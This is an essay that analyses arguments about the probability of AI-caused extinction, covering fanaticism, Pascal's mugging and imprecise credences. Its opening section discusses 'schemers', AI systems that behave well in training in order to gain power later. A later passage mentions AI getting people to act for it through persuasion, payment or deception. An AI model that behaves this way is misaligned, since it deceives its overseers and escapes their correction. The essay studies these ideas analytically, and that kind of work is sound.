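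People who worry about AI also use the principle, in what they call counting arguments. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) criticises one about "schemers", AI systems that behave well in training so that they can gain power later. Its proponents reason that a schemer could have almost any goal and still benefit from behaving well in training, whereas an AI that is not scheming must have goals from a narrower, harmless range. They conclude that there are more possible schemers, so training will probably produce one.

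Belrose and Pope reply that similar reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything useful. A network has far more ways to memorise its training examples and fail on new ones than to learn the general pattern, yet networks regularly learn the pattern. Training favours some results over others, so counting the possible results is little help in predicting which one it will produce. Carlsmith, whose report on scheming they were criticising, doesn't endorse the bare counting argument either, and says one must also consider what training favours. An AI might still become a schemer, but people need evidence about training to estimate how likely that is.

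### From "nobody knows" to almost certain disaster

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The book includes a story of how this might happen, but its *Resources for Part II* says the story "isn't a prediction". Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome is much easier to predict than the route. In the same way, a beginner who plays chess against a strong computer can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win.

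Their argument has roughly four premises:

1. People will build AI that is far more capable than they are.
2. They won't be able to choose its goals reliably, and most of the goals it could have are incompatible with human survival.
3. If it acts against people, it will win.
4. People won't get a second chance after a failure.

The chess comparison supports only the third premise. A beginner already knows that the computer is trying to win, and has a record of earlier games to go by. But much of the dispute about AI is over whether there will be an opponent.

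For the first premise, Alexander (2026) argues in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that AI progress will eventually level off, but that we have no compelling reason to expect this at any particular point, such as just below human ability. This is a good answer to someone who is sure that progress is about to stop. It doesn't show that the limit is far above human ability, because not knowing where the limit is gives no reason to place it there either. Alexander's better evidence is the record of progress. GPT-3 couldn't reliably add one trophy to two, GPT-4 could, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in the mathematics of fluids.

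Langosco (2023), in *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, gives the clearest defence of moving from uncertainty to a high probability. Langosco distinguishes activities that succeed by default from those that fail by default. Flying is now so safe that a crash usually requires several things to go wrong at once. A new computer program, however, usually crashes on its first run and still has a second bug after the programmer fixes the first. If a security engineer says a system is almost certainly insecure, the engineer's incomplete understanding of it is no reason to think it is secure.

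Langosco imagines Alice, who gives a high p(doom), and Bob, who says she must be overconfident because people are bad at predicting new technologies. Langosco has heard Bob's argument used to bring 10% down to 0.5% and also to bring 90% down to 10%, so uncertainty doesn't determine Bob's number. Langosco thinks Bob should instead give concrete reasons for optimism, such as a likely agreement to delay AGI while researchers solve alignment.

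The formula for model error from the discussion of flawed arguments shows what Alice and Bob disagree about. Suppose Alice's model gives a 99% chance of doom, there is a 30% chance that the model is wrong, and q is the chance of doom if it is wrong. Then

P(doom) = 0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × q

Alice, who thinks AI fails by default, might set q at 90%, which gives a total of 96%. Bob, who thinks it succeeds by default, might set q at 5%, which gives a total of 71%. They agree about how likely the model is to be wrong, but disagree about what to expect if it is wrong.

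Langosco applies this to an example in which the model's p(doom) is 99%. Most surprises would make things worse, because a safety researcher who has misunderstood the first AGI will struggle to make it safe. But some would help, such as unexpectedly good research or strict regulation. Together these might have a 10% chance of saving us, so the final estimate is about 90%. Langosco says that these aren't his own numbers and that his p(doom) isn't above 90%.

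He also claims that 90% isn't much harder to justify than 10%, because the base rate for a new technology causing extinction is close to zero and both are far above it. Whether that's true depends on how close to zero the base rate is. Moving from one in a million to 10% requires evidence that multiplies the odds by about 111,000, and moving from 10% to 90% requires a further factor of 81. If the base rate is one in 1,000, reaching 10% requires a factor of only 111, so getting from there to 90% takes nearly as much evidence again.

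### Objections to near-certainty

A very high estimate of the probability of doom requires every way of surviving to be very unlikely to work. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways humanity could survive. Scientific obstacles could keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, people could ban the research, the AI's goals could stop it from destroying us, or people could reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. If each has a 10% chance of working when the previous ones have failed, the probability of doom is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. For it to reach 90%, each must have less than a 3% chance.

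titotal made much the same objection to Langosco, using four steps that each needed a probability of about 97%. As they discussed the steps, the two found that they disagreed about which one was weakest. Langosco was least sure that anyone would build a far superhuman AI in the next 30 years or so, and thought humanity would almost certainly lose if such a system rebelled. titotal thought that people probably would build AI, but that it was very unlikely to defeat humanity. This was a more useful disagreement than the one about uncertainty they had started with.

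People can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the details. Langosco gives the example of people who said in February 2020 that Covid would be a disaster. They got many details wrong, but those details hardly mattered. In other cases, the details decide the outcome. Harford describes planners at a large mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their forecast might have been accurate, but they hadn't asked whether the power would come from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. If survival depends on how much warning people get, or on whether researchers can detect a dangerous system in time, people who can't predict those details can't predict extinction either.

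Selection is another reason for doubt. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people often go into AI research because they believe it can change the world, and then hear this constantly from their colleagues. Selection also affects the arguments, because someone who finds the case for doom convincing may spend years improving it, while someone who finds it absurd usually works on something else. The worried side will then have more answers to common objections, even if it is wrong.

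In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), writing as a newcomer, divides the debate into layers: the objections that first occur to people, the standard replies, and the replies to those. He found that most of his own objections had been in the first layer. As Gowers says, anyone who dismisses the danger should know the replies, but having the last word is weak evidence when one side has put in most of the time. This selection effect doesn't refute any particular argument, though, so sceptics still have to find the false premise.

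### Who has the burden of proof

Narayanan and Kapoor call the burden of evidence "asymmetric". In their view, people who cite high estimates to justify restricting freedom must defend those estimates and answer concerns about upward bias. They consider reasons why forecasters might underestimate the danger to be outside the scope of their essay. Cowen takes a similar view in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), arguing that worried people need a more convincing case and are too willing to give up freedom.

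Critics replied that the same uncertainty also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's own prediction that restrictions would increase the risk. One reader accepted the pair's advice to choose policies that help even if the danger is negligible, but asked why those policies shouldn't also have to help if the danger is high. A reader of Astral Codex Ten called the wider dispute "null hypothesis football", in which one side assumes zero risk until somebody proves danger and the other assumes danger until somebody proves safety.

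The dispute combines an evidential burden with a policy default. The evidential burden, the duty to support what you claim, applies equally to "the risk is high" and "the risk is low". If nobody meets it, the risk remains unknown. The policy default is what a government does in the meantime. It depends on what people value, how much harm each kind of mistake would do, and how easily they could reverse it.

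Courts and drug regulators have opposite defaults. A jury that thinks a defendant is 80% likely to be guilty should still acquit, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. The acquittal doesn't mean the defendant is probably innocent. A drug regulator keeps a new medicine off the market until the manufacturer shows it is safe and effective, but that doesn't mean an untested medicine is probably harmful.

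Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that governments must justify restrictions is a reasonable policy default, and someone with a p(doom) of 10% could accept it. A rule that companies must prove their systems safe before building them could be reasonable too, but neither rule is evidence of how high the risk is.

Gowers chooses a third response to not knowing, which is to study the problem. He joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried to be and thought the stakes were too high to leave the question unexamined. Studying the problem requires much less agreement about the probability than a ban or a decision to go ahead would.

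People also disagree about what would satisfy the burden of proof. Yglesias (2026) writes in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that Cowen has been challenging people who worry about AI to make predictions that others can invest in. Yglesias answers that such people have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as to buy Nvidia shares, and that it paid off well. Someone who expects AI to become very powerful and then dangerous should expect AI companies to do well first, and nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die. So if people who worry about AI fail Cowen's challenge, that is little reason to think the risk is low.

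### Ngo's dialogue

Sometimes two people disagree about a probability because they include different things in it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo noticed this in his debates with Yudkowsky and wrote about it in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*. People who follow what he calls inside-view norms report what their model of the world implies. People who follow Knightian norms first adjust for the possibility that their model is wrong in ways they can't identify. Someone who can't imagine humans and aliens ever cooperating might put the probability of cooperation near zero under inside-view norms, but at 10% or 30% under Knightian norms.

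Ngo thinks this uncertainty goes beyond ordinary doubt about an answer, because people may lack the right concepts. If you had asked someone 200 years ago whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023, they could have compared every science they knew and still not thought of computer science.

In Ngo's imaginary dialogue, one person says their credence in an AI catastrophe is 90%. The other asks how anyone could be so sure about something without precedent. The first replies that they have thought about it a lot and see "vanishingly few plausible paths to survival". The second says that nobody can forecast those paths well enough to justify such confidence, and both get frustrated. They never get to the explanation of the danger that the first wanted to give and the second wanted to hear. The second takes 90% to include an allowance for unknown errors, and thinks that allowance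 alone should be more than 10%.

Ngo's remedy is for the first person to begin with the model, by saying they see very few plausible ways for humanity to survive. Whether the listener thinks this justifies a credence of 10%, 50% or 90%, they can still ask why there are so few ways. Anyone who gives a number should say whether it includes an adjustment for Knightian uncertainty.

Ngo also suggests giving the unknown part separately. Suppose someone's view is 60% doom, 10% survival and 30% "my whole way of thinking about this may be wrong". Ngo admits that people, including himself, often add the last part to whichever side doesn't have the burden of proof. The same view then becomes a 60% chance of doom if the burden is on those who predict doom, and 90% if it is on those who predict survival.

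Clearer language can't settle every such dispute. One reader replied that Cowen's disagreement with Yudkowsky was about how to reason about new technologies, and would remain even if Yudkowsky said "at least 10%" instead of "over 90%". Another suggested that people name the circumstances in which their models would fail. Ngo thought this would miss the more serious cases, in which a central concept turns out not to apply.

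### A test for arguments from ignorance

Readers can test an argument that starts with "nobody knows" by keeping that premise and reversing the conclusion. If the reversed argument sounds about as convincing, the original must depend on another premise. Readers can then identify that premise, look for evidence for it, and check that it isn't something the speaker has just said nobody can know. If the conclusion is a policy, it helps to ask which mistake the policy is meant to avoid, because it may be reasonable even if the probability stays unknown.

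Cantrill, for example, demands extraordinary evidence for claims that AI will cause extinction. Someone could reply that it would be extraordinary for people to build something far more capable than themselves and stay in control of it, so they should expect to lose control unless they have extraordinary evidence that they won't. Neither argument is obviously better, because each depends on which claim someone finds extraordinary. This objection doesn't address Cantrill's other point, that software can affect the physical world only as far as people permit. People can investigate that by looking at what AI systems already control and how easily those systems can get someone to act for them through persuasion, payment or deception.

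## Small probabilities of very large losses

Many people who worry about AI say that nobody needs to settle the probability of catastrophe, because even a low one is enough to justify concern. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% risk of extinction is an expected loss of 80 million lives, and a 0.01% risk is an expected loss of 800,000.

Gowers applies the same arithmetic to research. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This figure is right if he means a fall of 0.1 percentage points, such as from 5% to 4.9%. If he means a thousandth of the existing risk, and that risk is 5%, the expected number is about 400,000.

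Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called her views techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%, which amounts to 1.2 billion expected deaths. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that 15% is about a thousand times too high for that label. Even a thousandth of her figure, 0.015%, would mean 1.2 million expected deaths.

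The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He was answering a 2023 editorial in *Nature* against talking about an AI doomsday when AI already poses risks today. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, but the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Seven people died on *Challenger*. Because an AI catastrophe could put eight billion lives at stake, Price wants a much stricter standard, and suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit.

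The aviation standard is hard to apply to AI because it sets a risk per flight, and it is unclear what would count as a flight in AI development. Airlines meet the standard and still have about three serious accidents a year.

Price also argues that people who want to set the danger aside have the heavier burden of proof, because wrongly ignoring it would do much more harm than wrongly worrying about it. This is convincing when the choice is between ignoring a danger and investigating it, but less so when the choice is between two policies that could both end badly. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI would increase existential risk, and by Price's rule even a small chance that they are right deserves attention.

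### Future generations and Pascal's mugging

The expected loss becomes much larger if it includes people who don't exist yet. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* describes people who reason that humanity's future could contain septillions of sentient beings. With one septillion (10²⁴), cutting the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would save a trillion lives in expectation, more than a hundred times the number of people alive today. Almost nothing else a government does could match that.

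Narayanan and Kapoor object that this reasoning implies reducing existential risk should always be everyone's top priority. They compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, the 17th-century argument that it is rational to believe in God, however unlikely it is that God exists, because believers may gain eternal happiness and unbelievers risk eternity in hell.

Pascal's mugging is a version with finite stakes, which *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) credits to Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Suppose a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to kill 10²⁰ people in another universe if you refuse. You think there is a one in a trillion chance that he can do it. The expected loss is 100 million lives, so you should apparently pay. If you lower your estimate, he can raise the number of victims.

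Narayanan and Kapoor make the same charge against calculations that count only people alive today. They say that the expected loss from even a 1% risk is so large that governments would have to consider stopping AI development, which would be very unwise when no sound method supports the 1%. But their objection is to the evidence for the estimate. If the 1% were well supported, drastic action might be sensible, and nobody would compare it to paying the mugger.

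### Fanaticism

Philosophers use the word fanaticism for the view that a tiny chance of a large enough gain or loss outweighs everything else. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, defines it for gains as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any certain benefit v, there is a finite benefit V so large that a chance ε of getting V is better than getting v for sure. Anyone who maximises expected value must accept this if value has no upper limit, because εV is greater than v whenever V is greater than v/ε.

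Most people find fanaticism absurd, but Wilkinson thinks our intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. So people can dismiss a risk as too small to matter even when it is 1%, which is plainly a mistake.

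The main argument for fanaticism is that people can reach it through a series of reasonable steps. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for 10 years that has a 99.9% chance of working. He then offers 100 years at 99.8%, and keeps making offers that multiply the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. Each swap seems worth making. You make 50,000 swaps and die that night, holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that had less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working.

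You can avoid this ending only by refusing at least one swap that offers ten times as much for a tiny loss of probability, or by denying that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas find both implausible, but they also find fanaticism implausible.

One reason is that fanatics, who prefer a tiny chance of a long enough life to any guaranteed finite lifespan, must also prefer the same tiny chance of living forever to any guaranteed finite lifespan. Another comes from the St Petersburg game, which pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Any prize the player wins is finite, so a player who maximises expected value would always swap it for another go.

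People can avoid fanaticism by putting an upper limit on value, so that extra good lives matter less and less as the total grows. Wilkinson objects that what we should do today might then depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, since their lives are part of the total. Beckstead and Thomas are even more sceptical of a limit on how bad things can get, because another year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less when there has already been a lot of it.

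The philosopher Bradley Monton objects to fanaticism on the grounds that maximising expected value works well for people who make the same bet many times, but nobody lives long enough to expect to win a one in a trillion bet. Wilkinson replies that countless people make moral bets, so some long shots will succeed. That reply is weaker for extinction from AI, because everyone who tries to prevent it is betting on the same event.

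### Treating tiny chances as zero

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton instead proposes probability discounting, which means treating small enough chances as zero whatever is at stake. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714. Discounting lets you ignore the mugger, but it requires someone to choose a cutoff.

Suppose we ignore any risk below a cutoff of one in a million. A 0.9 in a million risk of killing eight billion people then counts as nothing, while a 1.1 in a million risk counts as 8,800 expected deaths. Beckstead and Thomas discuss a cutoff of 0.00001 and point out that a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize could still outweigh any certain benefit, although it is barely more likely than chances that would be ignored. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who discount this way won't care whether a risk below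 the cutoff becomes much smaller or its outcome becomes much worse.

Whether a risk is small enough to ignore also depends on how people divide it up. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* estimates that crossing a road without looking carries about an 8 in a million risk of serious injury. If you ignored all risks below one in 100,000, you would ignore this one every time you crossed. But if you crossed that way once a day for 70 years, your chance of serious injury would be about 18%. Similarly, someone could divide a 1% risk of extinction from AI into 20,000 equally likely scenarios, each with a one in two million chance, and ignore them all.

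Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which ranks outcomes from worst to best and discounts only the extreme ends of the range. Dividing extinction into 20,000 scenarios no longer removes it from the calculation, because they are all grouped together at the bad end, but the cutoff is still arbitrary.

Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, offers a compromise without a fixed probability cutoff. His rule requires you to choose one option over another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. On its own, the rule settles few choices. But people are also very unsure how much value the rest of the world contains, and Tarsney shows that when this uncertainty is large enough, the rule recommends the same choice as maximizing expected value in many cases, without requiring anyone to pursue extremely small chances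 of enormous payoffs.

### Is AI risk a Pascalian case?

These puzzles hardly arise at the probabilities that most people worried about AI give. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work in AI safety, when asked for their chance of human extinction within a decade, gave numbers like 10%, 20% and 50%, but never one in a sextillion. The writer's own guess is about 1%, roughly the chance that a person has red hair.

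*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggests one in a million as a conservative limit, above which nobody should object that a risk is Pascalian. People already guard against risks of about that size. A jet engine fails roughly once in 400,000 flight hours, and pilots still plan for it before every take-off. Astronomers search for asteroids, though the chance of a planet-killing collision is between one in a million and one in 10 million per century.

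If the chance that AI kills everyone is one in a billion, whether the argument for preventing it resembles Pascal's mugging depends on whose lives count. For the roughly eight billion people alive today, the expected loss is about eight deaths, which wouldn't justify much. Pascal's mugger can always raise the expected loss by inventing more victims, but the number of living people is fixed. A one in a billion risk outweighs everything else only if we also count an enormous number of future people, and then the comparison is fair.

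The quality of the evidence may also matter. A reader of the same essay argued that a one in a trillion chance is Pascalian if someone made the number up and it could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, but not if it comes from a well-tested model of asteroids.

Anyone who dismisses AI risk as a Pascal's wager is assuming that the probability is tiny, which is what the two sides disagree about. From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* argues for a tiny number rather than assuming one. The chance that 20 fair coins all land heads is less than one in a million, and for 40 coins it is less than one in a trillion, so there is no reason to think every imaginable disaster has a probability of at least 1%. That is correct, but the coin probabilities are so small because the flips are independent and every coin must land heads. A sceptic still has to show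 that extinction from AI would need a similar number of independent failures.

### How much an action changes the risk

A high p(doom) doesn't fully answer the Pascalian objection either. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues that the relevant probability is the chance that you make a difference. In Thornley's example, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger says he can make the coin land heads if you give him your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the chance that your wallet will change the result is tiny, so this is still a mugging.

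For people alive today, the calculation is

expected lives saved = 8 billion × (risk without the action − risk with the action)

If the risk is 10% and one person's career lowers it by one in a billion, that career saves eight lives in expectation. If the risk is only 0.1% but a treaty halves it, the treaty saves four million lives in expectation.

Thornley thinks most individuals have a good enough chance of making a difference, because anyone is at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. That seems optimistic, since someone with such a connection to a president is still unlikely to change policy. Voting is a better comparison. In an election with 10 million voters, one vote might have a one in 10 million chance of deciding the result. But if the better government is worth $500 to each of 10 million people, the vote is worth $500 in expectation.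 Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, says it is hard to find a principle that excludes mainstream work on the long-term future but not voting and seatbelts. He still calls it naive to put preventing extinction above everything else if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion.

An action can also make things worse. One of Thornley's readers observed that many people in AI safety think some respected projects increase the danger, though they disagree about which ones. Suppose a project has a 3 in 10,000 chance of preventing extinction and a 2 in 10,000 chance of causing it. On balance, the project reduces the risk by 1 in 10,000, but a small error in either estimate could mean that it increases the risk.

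A reader of *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggested another useful test, which is to ask whether the same reasoning supports the opposite action equally well. The mugger's argument fails this test, since some unseen being might punish you for paying him. Pascal's wager fails it too, because a different god might punish Christians. But as Yudkowsky argued in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, a huge payoff doesn't by itself mean that opposite possibilities cancel out. There are good reasons to expect that testing AI systems for dangerous abilities would reduce the risk, and much weaker ones to expect that it would cause extinction. A halt to AI development by one country is harder to judge, because it could also give the lead to less careful developers.

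### Retreating from a high probability to a non-zero one

Suppose an advocate says that AI has a 20% chance of causing extinction and calls for a halt to its development. When a critic disputes the 20%, the advocate replies that even 1% would be too much. When the critic disputes the 1%, the advocate says that nobody can prove the risk is zero.

Falling back on a lower probability is legitimate if it is still high enough to justify the policy. A homeowner who is convinced that the wiring is dangerous can reasonably add that fire insurance is worth buying even if the wiring is fine. But it is a mistake to keep the same policy however far the probability falls. A non-zero chance of disaster isn't enough to justify one policy over another, because every option, including a halt, carries one.

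Some made-up costs show which policies survive. Suppose we value each life at $1 million, so that extinction is a loss of $8,000 trillion, and suppose each policy removes a tenth of the risk. A policy is then worth its cost if the risk is above

cost / (0.1 × $8,000 trillion)

| Policy | Cost | Risk of extinction needed |
|---|---|---|
| Research programme | $1 billion | 1 in 800,000 |
| Testing and incident reporting | $80 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
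| Long halt to frontier development | $8 trillion | 1 in 100 |

Someone who retreats from a risk estimate of 20% to 1% can still justify the halt, but only barely. At 0.1% they can no longer justify it, but can still support testing and research. At one in a million, none of the three is worth the money. Counting a septillion future people would lower all these thresholds to almost zero, but then a tiny chance that the halt itself leads to extinction would matter just as much.

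*The Basic Argument for AI Safety* starts from "even a 1% chance" and concludes only that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautions, without specifying what form they should take. That conclusion is reasonable given such a low probability. However, the 1% is the chance of developing, within a decade, technology that we can't be confident humanity would survive. If such technology had a 10% chance of killing everyone, the resulting risk of extinction would be 0.1%.

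How quickly someone lowers a probability under criticism is also evidence of how low it should be. A reader of *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* describes a debater who starts at 1%, drops to 0.1% after a minute of criticism and to 0.01% after another minute, then says that the stakes are still high enough. The critic has five more arguments of similar quality but no time to give them. If each would also have cut the estimate by a factor of ten, the debater would have ended up at one in a billion, and should take that into account now.

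MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, from the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, urges people to say what they believe. Someone who believes the risk is 20% but argues only from a 1% risk misleads listeners into thinking the whole case depends on an unlikely outcome.

Sceptics sometimes say the risk is practically zero but, when asked for evidence, fall back on the claim that nobody has proved it is high. That might be enough to reject an $8 trillion halt. But to reject the research programme at the costs in the table, they would have to argue that the risk is below 1 in 800,000, or show that the research would reduce it by much less than a tenth.

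## Imprecise credences

Some philosophers think that a person with poor evidence should hold a range of credences at once. An advocate who retreats from 20% to 1%, by contrast, still holds only one credence at a time. On the philosophers' view, someone could reasonably have a credence of 0.1% to 30% in an AI catastrophe by 2100 and refuse to narrow it. AI catastrophe here means human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity, or the death of more than 10% of people within five years.

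An imprecise credence is a belief state represented by a set of probabilities rather than a single number. Formally, a person's beliefs are a set of probability functions, called a credal set, and each function gives a precise probability to every claim the person has a view about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee. Each member has precise and consistent credences, and the whole committee represents one person.

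The lower probability of a claim is the lowest that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the highest. For AI catastrophe these are 0.1% and 30%. Each member's credences in catastrophe and no catastrophe must add up to 100%, so the credence in no catastrophe runs from 70% to 99.9%. In general,

upper P(X) = 1 − lower P(not X)

The two ends of a probability range don't show how each probability function in the set connects one claim with another, such as how much a failed safety test would change the probability it assigns to an AI catastrophe. This matters when new evidence arrives.

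### What an imprecise credence is not

Someone might believe there is a true level of risk and treat every value from 0.1% to 30% as equally likely. Their credence in catastrophe is then the average, about 15%, which is a single precise number however wide the range is. A person with an imprecise credence doesn't weight the values, so they have no average to calculate.

A precise credence can also be easy to move. Suppose one coin has landed heads 50 times in 100 tosses and nobody has tossed a second coin. A person might give heads 50% for both. If each coin then lands heads on its next toss, the rule of succession raises the estimate for the new coin to 67%, but the estimate for the tested coin stays at about 50%. Philosophers call the credence about the tested coin more resilient. Similarly, someone could put AI catastrophe at exactly 5% and expect a year of news to move them to 1% or 15%.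 DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, stresses that an imprecise credence isn't a forecast of where a precise one will settle after more thought. Someone who believes 40% but reports "35% to 45%" because they don't quite trust the number also has a precise credence.

Disagreement between people differs from imprecision, since each person may have a precise credence. A set of probability functions can represent a divided group, and the philosopher Isaac Levi argued that one person can be divided in the same way. But someone who knows that other people's estimates run from 0.1% to 30% may still be settled on 2%.

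### The case for imprecision

*Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) opposes imprecise credences but contains a good example in their favour. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and we have to estimate the probability that the next object will be toothpaste. There are no statistics about such bags and no obvious symmetries, so nothing favours 54% over 18%. Being able to think faster wouldn't help, because the evidence doesn't determine an answer.

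The philosopher James Joyce, whom Elga quotes, calls imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence". The evidence from reference classes for AI is similarly unspecific, because the historical record doesn't show how much weight each class should have.

Joyce also thinks a single number hides how much evidence someone has, since the tested coin and the untested one can both get 50%. With sets, the tested coin gets exactly 50% and the untested one gets the whole range from 0 to 100%. Defenders of precise credences can answer that resilience already marks the difference. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that resilience doesn't justify many people's preference for betting on the tested coin. The width of the interval isn't a reliable measure of how much evidence someone has, though, because two good witnesses who contradict each other can leave someone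 with a lot of evidence and a wide interval.

Another argument uses small bonuses to show that being undecided between two options is different from thinking they are equally good. Suppose a ticket pays $1,000 if some event happens, and your credence in the event ranges from 0.1% to 30%. The ticket's expected value then ranges from $1 to $300. You may have no preference between the ticket and $100 in cash, and still have none if the cash is raised to $101. But if your credence had been exactly 10%, the ticket and the $100 would have been equally good, and you would have preferred $101 to the ticket.

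DiGiovanni applies this to AI with the example of someone who can't tell whether a pause in AI development would raise or lower existential risk. Part of their evidence is an open letter supporting a pause, with almost 34,000 signatures. If the total rises to 40,000, they have slightly more evidence for a pause, but they may reasonably still be unable to tell. A defender of precise credences could say that such people have an exact credence but can't identify it accurately enough to know whether the new signatures are enough to favor a pause. The example doesn't rule this out, because it shows that people often feel undecided, but not that an ideal reasoner would be.

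Clifton's *You probably already like imprecise probabilities* argues that almost everyone accepts some imprecision. If a friend told you the chance of rain tomorrow was 0.50496847, you would think it silly, because no evidence about the weather could support all those digits. Clifton concludes that the only remaining question is how imprecise to be in each case. A reader replied that 0.5 is just as exact a number, and that the extra digits only make the estimate sound more resilient than it is. The reader also doubted that any real decision would depend on the extra digits. This doubt is fair for rain, and it limits what the example can show about AI, where the difference between 0.1% and 30% could change many decisions.

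### Learning from evidence

When new evidence arrives, each member of the committee updates separately, and the results form the new set. For each member,

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if catastrophe) / P(evidence if no catastrophe)

Suppose every member agrees that some evidence is ten times as likely if an AI catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The member at 0.1% moves to about 1%, and the member at 30% moves to about 81%. If the evidence is instead ten times as likely if no catastrophe is coming, the interval becomes about 0.01% to 4%. In both cases, the top member's odds are still about 430 times the bottom member's. Evidence that all the members interpret in the same way can narrow the interval only by moving them all towards 0 or all towards 100%.

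This creates a serious problem for someone who starts in complete ignorance, with every value from 0 to 1 in the set. Suppose they find evidence that multiplies the odds by 1,000. A starting probability of one in 100,000 rises to about 1%, one in 1,000 rises to about 50%, and 0 and 1 don't change. The updated values still cover everything from 0 to 1, and no amount of such evidence will narrow that interval. This is called belief inertia.

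Peter Walley, who wrote an influential book on imprecise probabilities, accepted that the full set of probability functions is of little practical use and said that someone with a set almost as wide can still learn. Susanna Rinard argues that nobody should ever have the full set. But if the set should include every function that the evidence allows, excluding the extreme ones requires a reason. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that the problem is much more general than this case. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the resulting dilemma for people who think beliefs should reflect only the evidence, since the ways of escaping inertia seem to break that principle too.

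Even when evidence narrows a set of credences, it may do so slowly. Suppose one member of the set starts as if a new coin had already landed heads in 99 of 100 tosses, and another as if it had landed tails in 99 of 100. Their credences in heads start at 99% and 1%. After 100 real tosses with 80 heads, they are at 89.5% and 40.5%, while someone using the rule of succession is already at 79%. After 1,000 tosses with the same share of heads, the two members are still at about 82% and 73%.

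Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory*, study how imprecision affects simulated players who watch coin tosses and can bet on every fifth one. Players with wide sets of probabilities learn more slowly and bet worse than a player who starts with a single flat distribution. The researchers have found no decision rule or rival method of updating that solves the problem. However, a long series of similar tosses quickly corrects a poor first guess. Nobody will observe a long series of AI catastrophes, so a precise but badly chosen starting point could do more harm in judging AI risk.

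New evidence can also widen an interval, which philosophers call dilation. In Roger White's example, you know nothing about some claim, X, so your credence in it is the interval from 0 to 1. Someone who knows whether X is true paints over the markings on a fair coin, then writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side. They toss the coin, and you see "X" on top.

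Your credence in heads was 50% before you looked. You now know that the coin landed heads if X is true and tails if X is false, so your credence in heads must equal your credence in X, which is 0 to 1. Seeing "not X" would have had the same effect, so you could have known before looking that you would go from 50% to complete uncertainty.

Suppose your credence in X is 0.1% to 30%. For the member of the set at 30%, the chance of heads with "X" on top is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%, and the chance of tails with "X" on top is 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%. Once "X" appears, that member's chance of heads is 15/(15 + 35), or 30%. By the same steps, the member at 0.1% ends up at 0.1%, so your credence in heads has spread from exactly 50% to a range of 0.1% to 30%.

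White thinks this shows a problem with imprecise credences, because a label you know nothing about shouldn't affect your view of a fair coin. But the label is irrelevant only to a member whose credence in X is exactly 50%. A group of people with different precise credences in X would spread out in the same way, and none of them would have made a mistake. Eva and Stern's *Comparative Opinion Loss* also shows that something like dilation occurs in a much wider class of theories.

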